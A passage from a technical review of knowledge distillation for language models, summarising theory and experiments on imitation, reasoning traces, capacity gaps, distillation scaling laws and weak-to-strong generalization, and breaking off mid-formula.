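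Moniri and Hassani prove a version of this for two-layer neural networks whose first layer takes a single training step. The student learns the easy part from the teacher's labels and retains the hard part from pretraining. But a single step preserves most of what the student knew, and much longer training on labels that ignore negation could teach the student to ignore it too.

They also study ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights. If the teacher's penalty is too small, the student's own penalty can make up for it, much as in self-distillation. If the teacher's penalty is too large, the teacher understates every effect. The student sees only the understated values, and its own penalty shrinks them further. Moniri and Hassani prove that a student using ordinary ridge regression cannot beat its teacher once the teacher's penalty reaches

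$$\lambda=\sigma^2\gamma,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the true labels and $\gamma$ is the number of features per training example. This value is also the best penalty for the teacher itself. Beyond it, the teacher has a consistent bias that this kind of student cannot undo. A student can still surpass even a teacher with the best penalty if its own penalty falls mostly on the features that matter least. That requires the student to know something about the task beforehand.

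### Blind spots and copied errors

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when a student trains on its teacher's labels for a long time. The models are linear and learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example. They first learn the directions in which the data vary most.

Suppose flats near a station rent for 200 euros more than the average flat of their size, flats far from one rent for 200 euros less, and the teacher has no feature for stations. It gives both kinds of flat the same label. A student with that feature learns from these labels that stations make no difference. Wu and colleagues prove that this error remains however many labels the student gets. With rents measured in hundreds of euros and squared errors halved, as is their convention, the student's loss is $\tfrac12\cdot 2^2=2$ higher than that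 of the same student trained on true rents.

Wu and colleagues' student starts with all its weights at zero, while Moniri and Hassani's starts with useful pretraining. But in a linear model, the starting point stops mattering after enough training on labels that cover both kinds of flat. A student that started with the correct weight for stations would lose it. The optimistic and pessimistic results are therefore compatible, and how much of its pretraining a student keeps depends partly on when training stops.

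The student inherits the teacher's other errors in full in the directions it has learned. In the remaining directions, Wu and colleagues' bound limits what it inherits to a fraction $4\delta^2$ of the teacher's error, where $\delta$ is a number below one half that sets the boundary between the two groups. At $\delta=0.1$, that is at most 4%. This filtering lets a student surpass a noisy teacher, provided that both models can represent the truth and that the truth involves only a few of the leading directions. If the teacher is wrong about a major pattern in the data, the student copies the error in full, because the error lies in a direction that the student learns early.

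Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, show how such a failure can go unnoticed. In their model, the truth is a small neural network that depends partly on a hidden factor. The teacher has the same structure without that factor, and the student learns only by imitating the teacher. They prove that strengthening the hidden factor does not change how well the student imitates the teacher at any point in training, but always raises the student's error on the real task. For the strongest factor and the most complex truth they tried, that error was about 0.27 higher than the imitation error, and a larger student made almost no difference.

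The result follows almost directly from the set-up, since the missing factor never influences the labels. It still matters in practice because developers commonly monitor training by how closely the student matches the teacher. Hara and Hino express the gap between the two errors as

$$\tfrac12 d(s,g)-\tfrac12 d(s,w)=\tfrac12 d(w,g)+\mathbb E[(g-w)(w-s)].$$

If the student copies the teacher perfectly, the last term is zero and the gap equals the teacher's error. In the rent table, the last term is −4, so the gap is $2.5-4=-1.5$, and the student is closer to the truth than to its teacher. The expression therefore covers students that succeed at the task despite imitating badly, as well as the reverse.

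Close imitation also limits how much a student can gain. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that a student classifier's improvement over its teacher is at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between student and teacher. A similar limit for squared error follows from the triangle inequality. If a student's disagreement with the rent teacher were only 0.04, its error would be at least $(\sqrt5-\sqrt{0.04})^2\approx 4.1$, compared with 1 for the straight-line student. Yao and colleagues prove a similar bound for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so a student that closely imitates an overconfident teacher becomes overconfident too.

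### Regions where the student or the teacher is better

A student can make up for a weakness in one part of a task with a strength in another. *Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (Feng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides inputs into those on which the student has the lower loss and those on which the teacher does. The student surpasses the teacher overall if its total advantage on the first group exceeds its total deficit on the second. If Pomeranians again make up 20% of the photographs, a student that classifies half of them correctly gains 10 percentage points on its teacher. It stays ahead as long as it misclassifies less than 12.5% of the other photographs.

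This decomposition is bookkeeping and doesn't explain where the student's advantage comes from. In Feng and colleagues' method, much of it probably comes from true labels. They first fine-tune both models on these labels and compare their losses, $L_S$ for the student and $L_T$ for the teacher, on each training example. During distillation, imitation of the teacher then gets the weight

$$\frac{L_S}{L_S+L_T},$$

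and the true label gets the rest. If the student's loss on an example is 3 and the teacher's is 1, imitation gets a weight of 0.75. On a Pomeranian with the losses reversed, imitation gets 0.25 and the true label gets 0.75. The method can therefore correct a consistent false belief, but only because someone has supplied the right answers. Without them, a developer could not tell which region an example belongs to.

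Feng and colleagues tested the method on medical tasks in English and Japanese, with a teacher of 8 billion parameters and a student of 3 billion. The student averaged 0.763, compared with 0.773 for the teacher and 0.655 for the same student model fine-tuned on true labels alone. The student beat its teacher at finding medical terms in text (0.711 to 0.667 on the stricter measure) but did worse on cancer staging (0.600 to 0.677). These figures use the student's best checkpoint on each task, so they may slightly overstate its performance.

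### Faster training towards the same solution

Distillation can also be useful without producing a better final model. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026), the teacher has all the features of each example and the student is given only some of them. The teacher is as good as its features allow, so its prediction is the true average label for each input. Xie and colleagues prove for generalized linear models, which include logistic regression, that a student trained on the teacher's predictions converges to the same solution as one trained on true labels. The distilled student has less random error along the way.

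Suppose that 70% of the photographs of a certain blurry kind show dogs. Each true label is a one or a zero, so a student that averages 100 of them will typically be off by about 0.046 in its estimate of that share. The teacher gives 0.7 every time. With enough examples both students reach 0.7, but the one trained on the teacher's outputs has less noise to average out. Xie and colleagues prove that this advantage grows with the variance of the labels and disappears when the input fully determines the label.

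They saw a similar pattern when they trained GPT-2 small with the larger GPT-2 medium as its teacher. They divided web text into groups by how uncertain a model was about the next token. On every group, the distilled student reached the same loss as the ordinary one in fewer training steps, and the reduction was largest on the least predictable text.

This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that distilled students end up better than students trained directly, because the two students in their comparison have different supplies of labels. The direct student has a limited number of true labels, while the distilled student has unlimited labels from a strong teacher. One simulation used 2,000 true labels and 500,000 from the teacher. Xie and colleagues give both students the same inputs. Distillation can thus make up for a shortage of true labels, but in Xie and colleagues' setting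 it brings no lasting advantage when true labels are plentiful.

Xie and colleagues' proof assumes that the teacher's predictions are right on average, so it doesn't cover a teacher that is systematically wrong. The argument about noise still applies to such a teacher. If the teacher gave the blurry photographs a 0.2 chance of showing a dog, the student would settle on 0.2 as quickly as it would otherwise have settled on 0.7.

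## Experiments on copying a stronger model's answers

Most imitation experiments train a weak open model on text from a much stronger commercial one and measure how much of the gap between them closes. In 2023, very little of it did. Later experiments have closed much more of the gap in reasoning, but the improvement in factual knowledge has been much smaller.

### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models nearly matched ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers, for example, put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Meta's LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data, most of it from conversations that ChatGPT users had posted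 online.

About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and rated roughly 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the ratings soon stopped rising as the researchers added data. On standard tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the imitation models did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a test of short factual answers on which ChatGPT scored 31.

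| Imitation data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

The raters had been judging style. After training on 150 million tokens, the imitation model wrote a list in 81% of the cases where ChatGPT did. Plain LLaMA did so in 13%, and a second answer from ChatGPT did so in 83%. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's answers and 98% of the imitation model's to have an authoritative tone. In one example, the imitation model explained a reinforcement-learning algorithm in the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a closing summary, but the content was wrong throughout. A rater who didn't know the field would have to look up each point to notice the errors. The researchers had also left out programming questions, where running the code can expose a mistake, because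 crowd workers couldn't review them reliably.

Style is easy to copy because it varies little between questions, so a student can learn it from every example. A fact usually helps with only a few questions, and a student can't learn it from conversations that never mention it. Gudibande and colleagues point out that their data was about a thousand times smaller than what a model sees in pretraining. They think fine-tuning mostly trains a model to bring out what it already knows, and that training it on answers it doesn't know may teach it to guess. The result from the narrow dataset fits this view. Its 6,000 questions can't have covered many of the test's facts, so much of the gain probably came from practice at giving short factual answers.

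Using a larger base model (the model before fine-tuning) raised scores much more than adding imitation data did. The researchers concluded that open developers should work on better base models. However, they tested only plain imitation, mostly with ordinary chat answers, which show little of the work behind a solution.

### Explanations and long reasoning

In June 2023, Microsoft researchers trained Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model built on LLaMA, on several million step-by-step explanations that ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave for their answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca matched ChatGPT and more than doubled the score of Vicuna, a model of the same size, but it stayed behind GPT-4. Orca's training data was both richer and far larger than that of earlier imitation models, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the explanations and how much from the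 amount of data.

By 2025, training on a thousand examples could improve a student more than training on 150 million tokens of chat had. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 hard questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. A reasoning trace is the long working-out that a model writes before its answer, including checks and changes of approach. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, for 26 minutes on 16 processors. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, although an automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of the 1,000 training solutions as correct. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, or one more question out of 30, while training on 1,000 examples chosen at random gave only 36.7%.

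*LIMO* (2025) reported a similar result with the same base model, whose score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.5% to 57.1% after training on 817 carefully chosen solutions. The experimenters then trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same solutions. This older model has the same size and architecture but weaker pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code, and it scored 10.0%. On MATH500, an easier set of competition problems, the newer model scored 94.8% and the older one 60.4%.

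The comparison supports the 2023 conclusion that the base model matters most. Base models have improved since then, which helps explain why imitation now seems to work so much better. The form of the data matters too. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on ordinary short solutions, and its MATH500 score fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. Fine-tuning it on 4,618 long traces instead raised the score to 89.2%. The student trained on long traces also wrote about 16,000 tokens per AIME problem, compared with about 800 for the original model, so part of what it learned was to use more inference compute.

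### Training on damaged traces

To find out what a student learns from long traces, Li, Cao and colleagues damaged the traces before training the student on them. The teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, and all 4,618 original traces ended in a correct answer. The table gives the student's average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Traces used for training | Average accuracy |
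|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Undamaged | 66.3% |
| An equal number of traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |
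| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

The results are less clear-cut than Li, Cao and colleagues' conclusion that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of single steps hardly does. Shuffling a third of the steps did about as much harm as randomising 70% of the digits, so the student tolerated a fair amount of either kind of damage. A trace with a wrong final answer can also contain pages of sound work. The averages depend on very small tests, and three AIME questions account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points that students lost by learning from wrong answers.

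The heavily shuffled traces give the clearer evidence. Over 92% of answers from the student trained on them opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. The student learned the style of careful reasoning but gained no accuracy from it, much like the imitation models of 2023. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes the same failure in small students of reasoning models. These students sometimes repeat themselves and keep reflecting until they run out of room for an answer.

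Experiments on artificial tasks, where a program can check every step, suggest an even weaker link between trace and answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained half-billion-parameter models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example included the steps of a standard search algorithm. When they swapped these traces between mazes, so that the steps were unrelated to the maze, the models found paths about as well as before, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

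This seems to conflict with Li, Cao and colleagues' experiment, in which steps from other problems did harm. The reason may be that a swapped maze trace is still a complete and orderly search, whereas their traces each mixed steps from many problems. Or the maze models may have learned to find the path directly from the maze and treat the trace as padding, which wouldn't work for a long calculation. Neither experiment shows which explanation is right.

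A correct answer is weak evidence that the student has learned to reason as the trace does. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models learned to solve grade-school arithmetic problems from valid traces only. On problems with 15 operations, 98.3% of their outputs combined a valid derivation with a correct answer. With 23 operations, only 39.7% did, and 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid derivation. Correct traces also aren't always the best ones to train on. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), most of the small students did best with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and worst with program-generated traces that were correct by construction.

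### Abilities already present or newly added

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their base model could already reason because its pretraining data contained so much reasoning, and that the 1,000 examples "just" activate this ability. *LIMO* makes the same argument. The rival view is that a teacher's traces give the student new abilities.

Researchers usually test this by letting the original model try each question many times. If it solves a question with probability $p$ per attempt, it succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

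$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem with probability $p=0.01$ on each independent attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in $k=256$ attempts. If distillation only makes solutions the original model could already produce more frequent, the original model should catch up with the distilled one when both get enough attempts.

Some results fit that prediction. Li, Cao and colleagues found that, on a set of olympiad problems, one answer from a distilled student was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 answers from the same model before distillation, as chosen by a perfect judge. Models that gained little from extra attempts, such as Llama-3.1-8B, also gained little from training on the traces.

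*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found contrary evidence when it compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the version DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The distilled version solved more problems at every number of attempts up to 256. The study concludes that the teacher had supplied new patterns of reasoning.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tried to reconcile such findings. They trained a student on a teacher's answers, using only questions that the base model could already solve in some of its attempts. The student's single-sample accuracy rose, but the range of questions it could solve at all didn't grow meaningfully. DeepSeek's student, trained on 800,000 examples, improved on both measures. Kim and colleagues infer that distillation widens a student's range only when the data brings new knowledge.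 But the two students also differed in the number of training examples and the difficulty of the questions, and no one directly measured the knowledge in the 800,000 examples.

Another of their experiments shows how much a student can gain from a teacher with no outside knowledge. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning on 7,500 mathematics problems, then used the result to teach the original model. The original model's score on test problems rose from 62.6% to 74.2%, close to its teacher's 74.8%. When they trained the original model on its own correct answers instead, it reached only 63.4%.

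Part of the disagreement is about words. A model that fails a question 256 times in a row may still have about a 1% chance of solving it on each attempt. Whether distillation "adds" the ability or "brings it out" then depends on how rare success has to be before the ability counts as absent. Neither label fits well when a model can carry out each step of a solution but can't put the steps together.

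### Reasoning, answers and facts

Two experiments from 2026 examined this question for on-policy distillation. Li, Kong and colleagues (*Every Coin Has Two Sides*, 2026) tested whether students learn a teacher's reasoning or its answers to particular problems. They had each teacher try a large set of mathematics problems four times, then built training sets of 25,000 problems each: one of problems the teacher had solved every time, one of problems it had failed every time, and one chosen at random. Students reached nearly the same accuracy with all three sets.

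A teacher with a 30% chance of solving a problem fails four times in a row in 24% of cases, so "failed every time" doesn't show that the teacher can't solve it. And because the teacher only grades the student's steps, it can be useful even on a problem it can't finish. The result may not carry over to imitation, where the student copies the teacher's failed solution, though the s1 data and the wrong-answer traces suggest that imitation still works when many of the copied solutions are wrong.

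Students that trained only on English mathematics also improved on Chinese mathematics and on programming, provided that teacher and student came from the same base model. With a teacher from a different base model, the gains stayed mostly within the kind of problem used in training. Weaknesses also transferred across subjects. One teacher was worse at science than its student, and the student's science score fell below its starting point even when all the training problems were mathematical. Most of the students in these experiments had already learned long reasoning from an earlier teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

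Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated reasoning from facts with an artificial arithmetic. Each "fact" is a table that assigns a random digit to every pair of digits, so a model can only memorise it. To combine two four-digit numbers, the model looks up each pair of digits in the table that the question names. The "skill" is carrying out seven such operations in the right order. In a chain, each operation uses the result just before it, as in $((a\circ_1 b)\circ_2 c)\circ_3 d$. In a tree, such as $(a\circ_1 b)\circ_3(c\circ_2 d)$, the model has to keep one result while it works out another, then combine them.

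Tang and Yang began with a student that knew 20 tables and could follow chains. They made two teachers from copies of it. One also knew five more tables, and the other could also solve trees. They did this with four base models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters and distilled each teacher back into the starting student, using the reverse divergence that has become the default. Students taught by the tree teacher solved 79.1% of trees with shapes that neither they nor the teacher had seen in training, compared with 0.7% in a control run where the teacher was the unchanged starting student. Students taught by the teacher with the extra tables answered 13.1% of single questions about those tables and 0.5% of chains built from them.

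The scoring makes the factual failure look more complete than it was, because an answer counts only if all four digits are right. If digits go wrong independently, getting 13% of whole answers right corresponds to getting about 60% of digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. In one failed lookup that Tang and Yang print, the student wrote 0135 instead of 8135. The students had learned a good part of the tables, but not reliably enough for a chain that needs 28 correct lookups.

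Changing the loss to the forward divergence made a large difference to the facts and almost none to the skill.

| Model and test | Reverse divergence | Forward divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, new facts | 10.95% | 54.10% |
| Gemma-2-2B, new facts | 32.95% | 94.10% |
| Qwen3-4B, unseen trees | 76.8% | 76.4% |

This happens because the reverse divergence weights each possible continuation by the probability the student already gives it. Suppose the teacher gives the right digit a probability of 0.9999, while the student gives it 0.001 and puts the rest on one wrong digit. Under the forward divergence, one training step pushes the right digit's logit up by 1.00, in the units of the tea example. Under the reverse divergence, the push is about 0.016, so a student that doesn't know a fact gets almost no help in finding it. The reverse divergence works well for a student that knows the tables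 and is only unsure which operation comes next, because that student already gives the right continuation some probability.

With the forward divergence, students learned the facts almost equally well whether the student or the teacher had written the text. For trees, the student's own text usually worked better. ToDi, a hybrid loss that mixes the two divergences token by token, outperformed both on Qwen3-4B, with 64.3% on facts and 86.4% on trees.

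These results don't necessarily contradict those of Gudibande and colleagues, whose models learned no facts from ChatGPT's text, even though training on a teacher's text amounts to using the forward divergence. Tang and Yang's training questions covered the same tables they later tested, while the ChatGPT conversations mostly didn't cover the facts in Natural Questions. A skill can carry over to cases that the training data leaves out, but an arbitrary fact has to be in the data.

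Tang and Yang repeated the test in ordinary language with Qwen3-4B, using only the reverse divergence. One teacher had memorised the answers to 809 questions about events of 2026 and scored 84.6% on them. Its student fell from 11.3% to 9.6%, even though the distillation used those same questions. A second teacher had learned from worked competition mathematics and solved 88 of 201 new problems. Its student improved from 35 to 48, closing only about a quarter of the gap. Some of that gain may be chance, because the first teacher's student also improved on these problems, from 35 to 39, although its teacher solved just 28.

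### Comparisons with the teacher

Few of these students surpassed their teachers, and the evidence is weak where one seems to have done so. The s1 student scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, below its Gemini teacher's 60.0%. Li, Cao and colleagues report that their student averaged 66.3% on the four mathematics tests and that its teacher, QwQ, averaged 64.2%. Three competition questions account for that lead. Li, Cao and colleagues also report 33.3% for QwQ on AIME 2024, but Muennighoff and colleagues and *LIMO* both report 50.0%, which would put the teacher ahead. The original Qwen model's score on the same 30 problems also varies across the three studies, from 16.5% to 26.7%.

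Other students, which Li, Cao and colleagues trained on 7,000 or 17,000 of QwQ's traces, beat QwQ more convincingly at following instructions, an ability they hadn't learned from it. On a test of this ability, the original Qwen model scored 78.7%, the students between 70.6% and 75.8%, and QwQ only 42.5%. The students gained much of QwQ's mathematical ability and lost little of their ability to follow instructions, which is a practical example of students surpassing their teacher because of their own pretraining.

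None of the students in these experiments had more than 32 billion parameters, and those in the most carefully controlled experiments had 7 billion or fewer. A much larger student might learn facts from fewer examples, or might already have learned most of what its teacher could provide. The long-trace experiments also rely mainly on mathematics and programming, where a short answer or a set of tests shows whether the student succeeded. It is much harder to measure whether copied reasoning improves a legal argument or a research plan, and the favourable ratings of 2023 are a reason not to rely on readers' preferences to decide.

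## Experiments varying the relative strength of teacher and student

The imitation experiments mostly paired a weak student with one much stronger teacher. Other researchers have used teachers ranging from far stronger than the student to far weaker. A better teacher usually produces a better student, but the benefit can level off or reverse, and a weak teacher sometimes helps a stronger student.

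### Stronger teachers and the distillation scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the amount of text it trains on. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked one out for distillation. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from their teachers' full probabilities. Their loss on real text follows

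$$L_S=L_T+h\left(\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}\right)^{g},\qquad h=L_T^{-u}\left[1+(r/r_0)^{1/s}\right]^{-vs}.$$

Here $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N$ is the number of parameters in the student and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. The factor $h$ depends on $L_T$ and on $r$, which is $L_T$ divided by the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining letters are positive constants. The formula's predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through $L_T$.

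The second term measures how far the student falls short of imitating its teacher. It shrinks as the student grows or trains for longer, and it increases as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Suppose this term were $4/L_T^2$ for a particular student. Teachers with losses of 3, 2 and 1.5 would then produce students with losses of 3.44, 3.00 and 3.28, respectively. The student gets worse when the teacher's loss falls from 2 to 1.5, an effect called the capacity gap.

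Every factor in the second term is positive, so the formula always gives the student a higher loss than its teacher. But some students in the experiments had a lower loss than their teachers, so the law doesn't fit all of its own data.

Busbridge and colleagues mainly compared distillation with ordinary training without a teacher, using equal compute and measuring next-token loss. If a teacher already exists and the compute for running it isn't counted, distillation gives the lower loss up to a certain amount of student training, which rises with the student's size. Beyond that amount, ordinary training reaches the same loss. If the compute budget also includes training the teacher, ordinary training gives the lower loss at every budget they considered. A developer who wants a single model is therefore better off not training a teacher just to distil it, but training one can be worthwhile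 if it serves several students or is useful in its own right.

Distillation loses its advantage with more data because a teacher's probabilities help mainly by removing the noise in real text, as in Xie and colleagues' analysis. With a lot of data, that noise averages out even without a teacher, while the teacher's errors remain. Busbridge and colleagues add that, with enough data, ordinary training finds the best solution a model of the student's size can represent, whereas distillation does so only with an ideally chosen teacher.

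### How large the capacity gap is

*Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had already described the problem as "large teacher, poor student". In *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Li and colleagues then proposed that the best teacher has about 2.5 times as many parameters as the student. They took open models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, deleted the least important parts of each, and retrained what was left with the original model as its teacher. A straight line fitted the best teacher-student pairs with an $R^2$ of 0.9957.

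The fit is less impressive than it looks because each student's size was set as a fraction of its teacher's, and the best fraction was always around 40%, so the best pairs were bound to lie close to a straight line. Making a student of a given size from a larger teacher also requires deleting more of the original model, so some of the apparent capacity gap may be damage from those deletions.

Zhang and colleagues also distilled two versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 into students with 3 billion parameters. The student of the 7-billion-parameter version scored 22.5 on the DROP reading test, and the student of the 13-billion-parameter version scored 18.9, although the larger teacher did much better on the test. Under Busbridge and colleagues' law, two teachers of different sizes with the same loss produce equally good students, which suggests that size itself isn't the cause. A fixed size ratio appears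 when every teacher has had the standard amount of training data for its size, because size then determines loss.

For image classifiers, a teacher's calibration, or how closely its confidence matches its accuracy, seems to matter more than the accuracy itself. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) used 17 teachers to train two small networks on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Differences in the teachers' accuracy accounted for 68% of the variation in accuracy for one student network and 56% for the other. Differences in their calibration error accounted for 92% and 90%. An overconfident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one class, so the student learns little more from its output than from an ordinary label.

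The researchers then raised the temperature of the teachers' outputs, which makes a teacher less confident without changing its accuracy. With standard distillation, six pairs of similar networks gained between 0.13 and 0.99 percentage points. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlation, though the effect is small. One student reached 75.8%, compared with 75.6% for its larger teacher and 73.3% for the same small network trained without a teacher. It clearly beat the network without a teacher and narrowly beat its own teacher, helped by also training on the true labels.

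*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, April 2026) examined how much the capacity gap between teacher and student matters when students learn from a teacher's written solutions. It repeated an earlier study's mathematics experiments with Qwen2.5 students and also compared each student with the same model before distillation, which the earlier study had not done. Distillation had made the student worse in most cases, so the earlier study had mostly been ranking students by how much distillation had harmed them.

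Kajitsuka and colleagues then selected 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and trained each student on every problem its teacher had solved. They looked for tasks on which the weaker teacher was better for the smallest students but lost this advantage with larger ones. Among the tasks where distillation helped, they found this pattern on 8 of 11 when the teachers had 14 and 72 billion parameters, but on only 2 of 10 when one teacher wrote short solutions and the other long ones. On two tasks, the stronger teacher solved 1.3 to 1.9 times as many training problems as the weaker one, and its students did as well or better at every size. The counts are rough, because each result comes from a single run with about 100 test questions, and chance can easily shift such a score by five points. Still, the results give developers little reason to avoid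 a much better teacher.

### Teachers of equal strength

In an influential early paper, *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) showed that a student can surpass a teacher of the same design. They trained a network on labelled data, then trained a fresh network of the same design on the first one's outputs. On CIFAR-100, they tested four sizes of a design called DenseNet, and at every size the student's error rate was 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points lower than its teacher's. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, five of eight students did better than their teachers and three did slightly worse. Two small language models also outperformed their teachers, but only when they trained on the actual next words as well as the teacher's outputs.

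Furlanello and colleagues continued the chain for up to three generations of students. In one chain, the error rate went from 17.16% for the first teacher to 16.26%, 16.30% and 15.50% for the successive students. In another, it went from 17.69% to 16.62%, 16.44% and 16.72%. Two first-generation students that differed only in their random starting point had error rates of 16.95% and 17.61%, so it's hard to tell most of the later changes from chance. The researchers conclude that the gains stop after a few generations.

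These are wins in the single-answer comparison and, because the teacher is the same network with ordinary training, in the no-teacher comparison too. In the extra-compute comparison, however, the best single student of one of these types had an error rate of 16.59%, higher than the 15.68% of an ensemble of four networks of that type built by other researchers.

Furlanello and colleagues also trained a DenseNet on the outputs of weaker networks of another design. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-100.

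| Weaker teacher | DenseNet student | Same DenseNet without a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 30.05% | 24.93% | 17.69% |
| 25.32% | 18.49% | 17.69% |
| 20.88% | 17.52% | 17.69% |
| 19.08% | 16.79% | 17.69% |

The student surpassed its teacher every time, but with the two weakest teachers it would have done better without a teacher. Many claims about weak teachers are based on only one of these comparisons.

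### Weak teachers and what the student already knows

The best-known experiments with weak teachers use both. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned small models from the GPT-4 family on true labels, used them to label new examples, and trained larger models on those labels. For each pair they also trained the larger model on true labels, as a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered,

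$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}.$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A fraction above 0 means the student beats its teacher, and a fraction below 1 means training on true labels would have worked better.

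Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether a review is favourable, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, they recovered over 40% when the two models were close in strength and almost nothing with the weakest teachers. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, they usually recovered about 10%.

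Burns and colleagues raised some of these figures. On the language tasks, they added a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. For the weakest teacher and the largest student, median recovery rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess, they used a chain in which each model labelled data for a slightly larger one. This worked better than a single large step, but the same method brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on predicting preferences.

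Other results suggest that the students were mostly using what they already knew. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in a prompt as they did after fine-tuning. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as the student began to learn the teacher's mistakes. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires true labels.

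Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied why some pairs gain more than others. They measured how similar two models' mistakes are by comparing the models' observed agreement with the agreement that their accuracies would produce by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}.$$

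On two-choice questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of the questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. (The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.)

Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of open models on 15 tasks and found that students gained more when their mistakes differed more from the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85. It weakened to −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation in gain. A developer could use this similarity to choose a teacher because, unlike the disagreement in the misfit inequality, it can be measured before the student trains on the teacher's labels.

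The students started at an average accuracy of 75.1%, below the 79.2% of their smaller but already fine-tuned teachers, and reached 82.5%. With true labels, they reached 86.3%. When the teacher was wrong and a student trained on true labels was right, the weakly taught student was right 71.9% of the time, so it relied heavily on its own knowledge. When the teacher was right and the student trained on true labels was wrong, the weakly taught student was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge the student took from its teacher. Some of it could be luck, because on a two-choice question any student that avoids the wrong answer gives the right one.

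### Weak teachers in pretraining

These students had finished their pretraining before they met a weak teacher. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tested weak teachers during pretraining itself. They trained 24 teachers, in four sizes and on six amounts of text, and used each to teach a model of 1.7 billion parameters over 50 billion tokens. The student's loss was a mixture,

$$(1-w)\times\text{loss on the actual next token}+w\times\text{divergence from the teacher},$$

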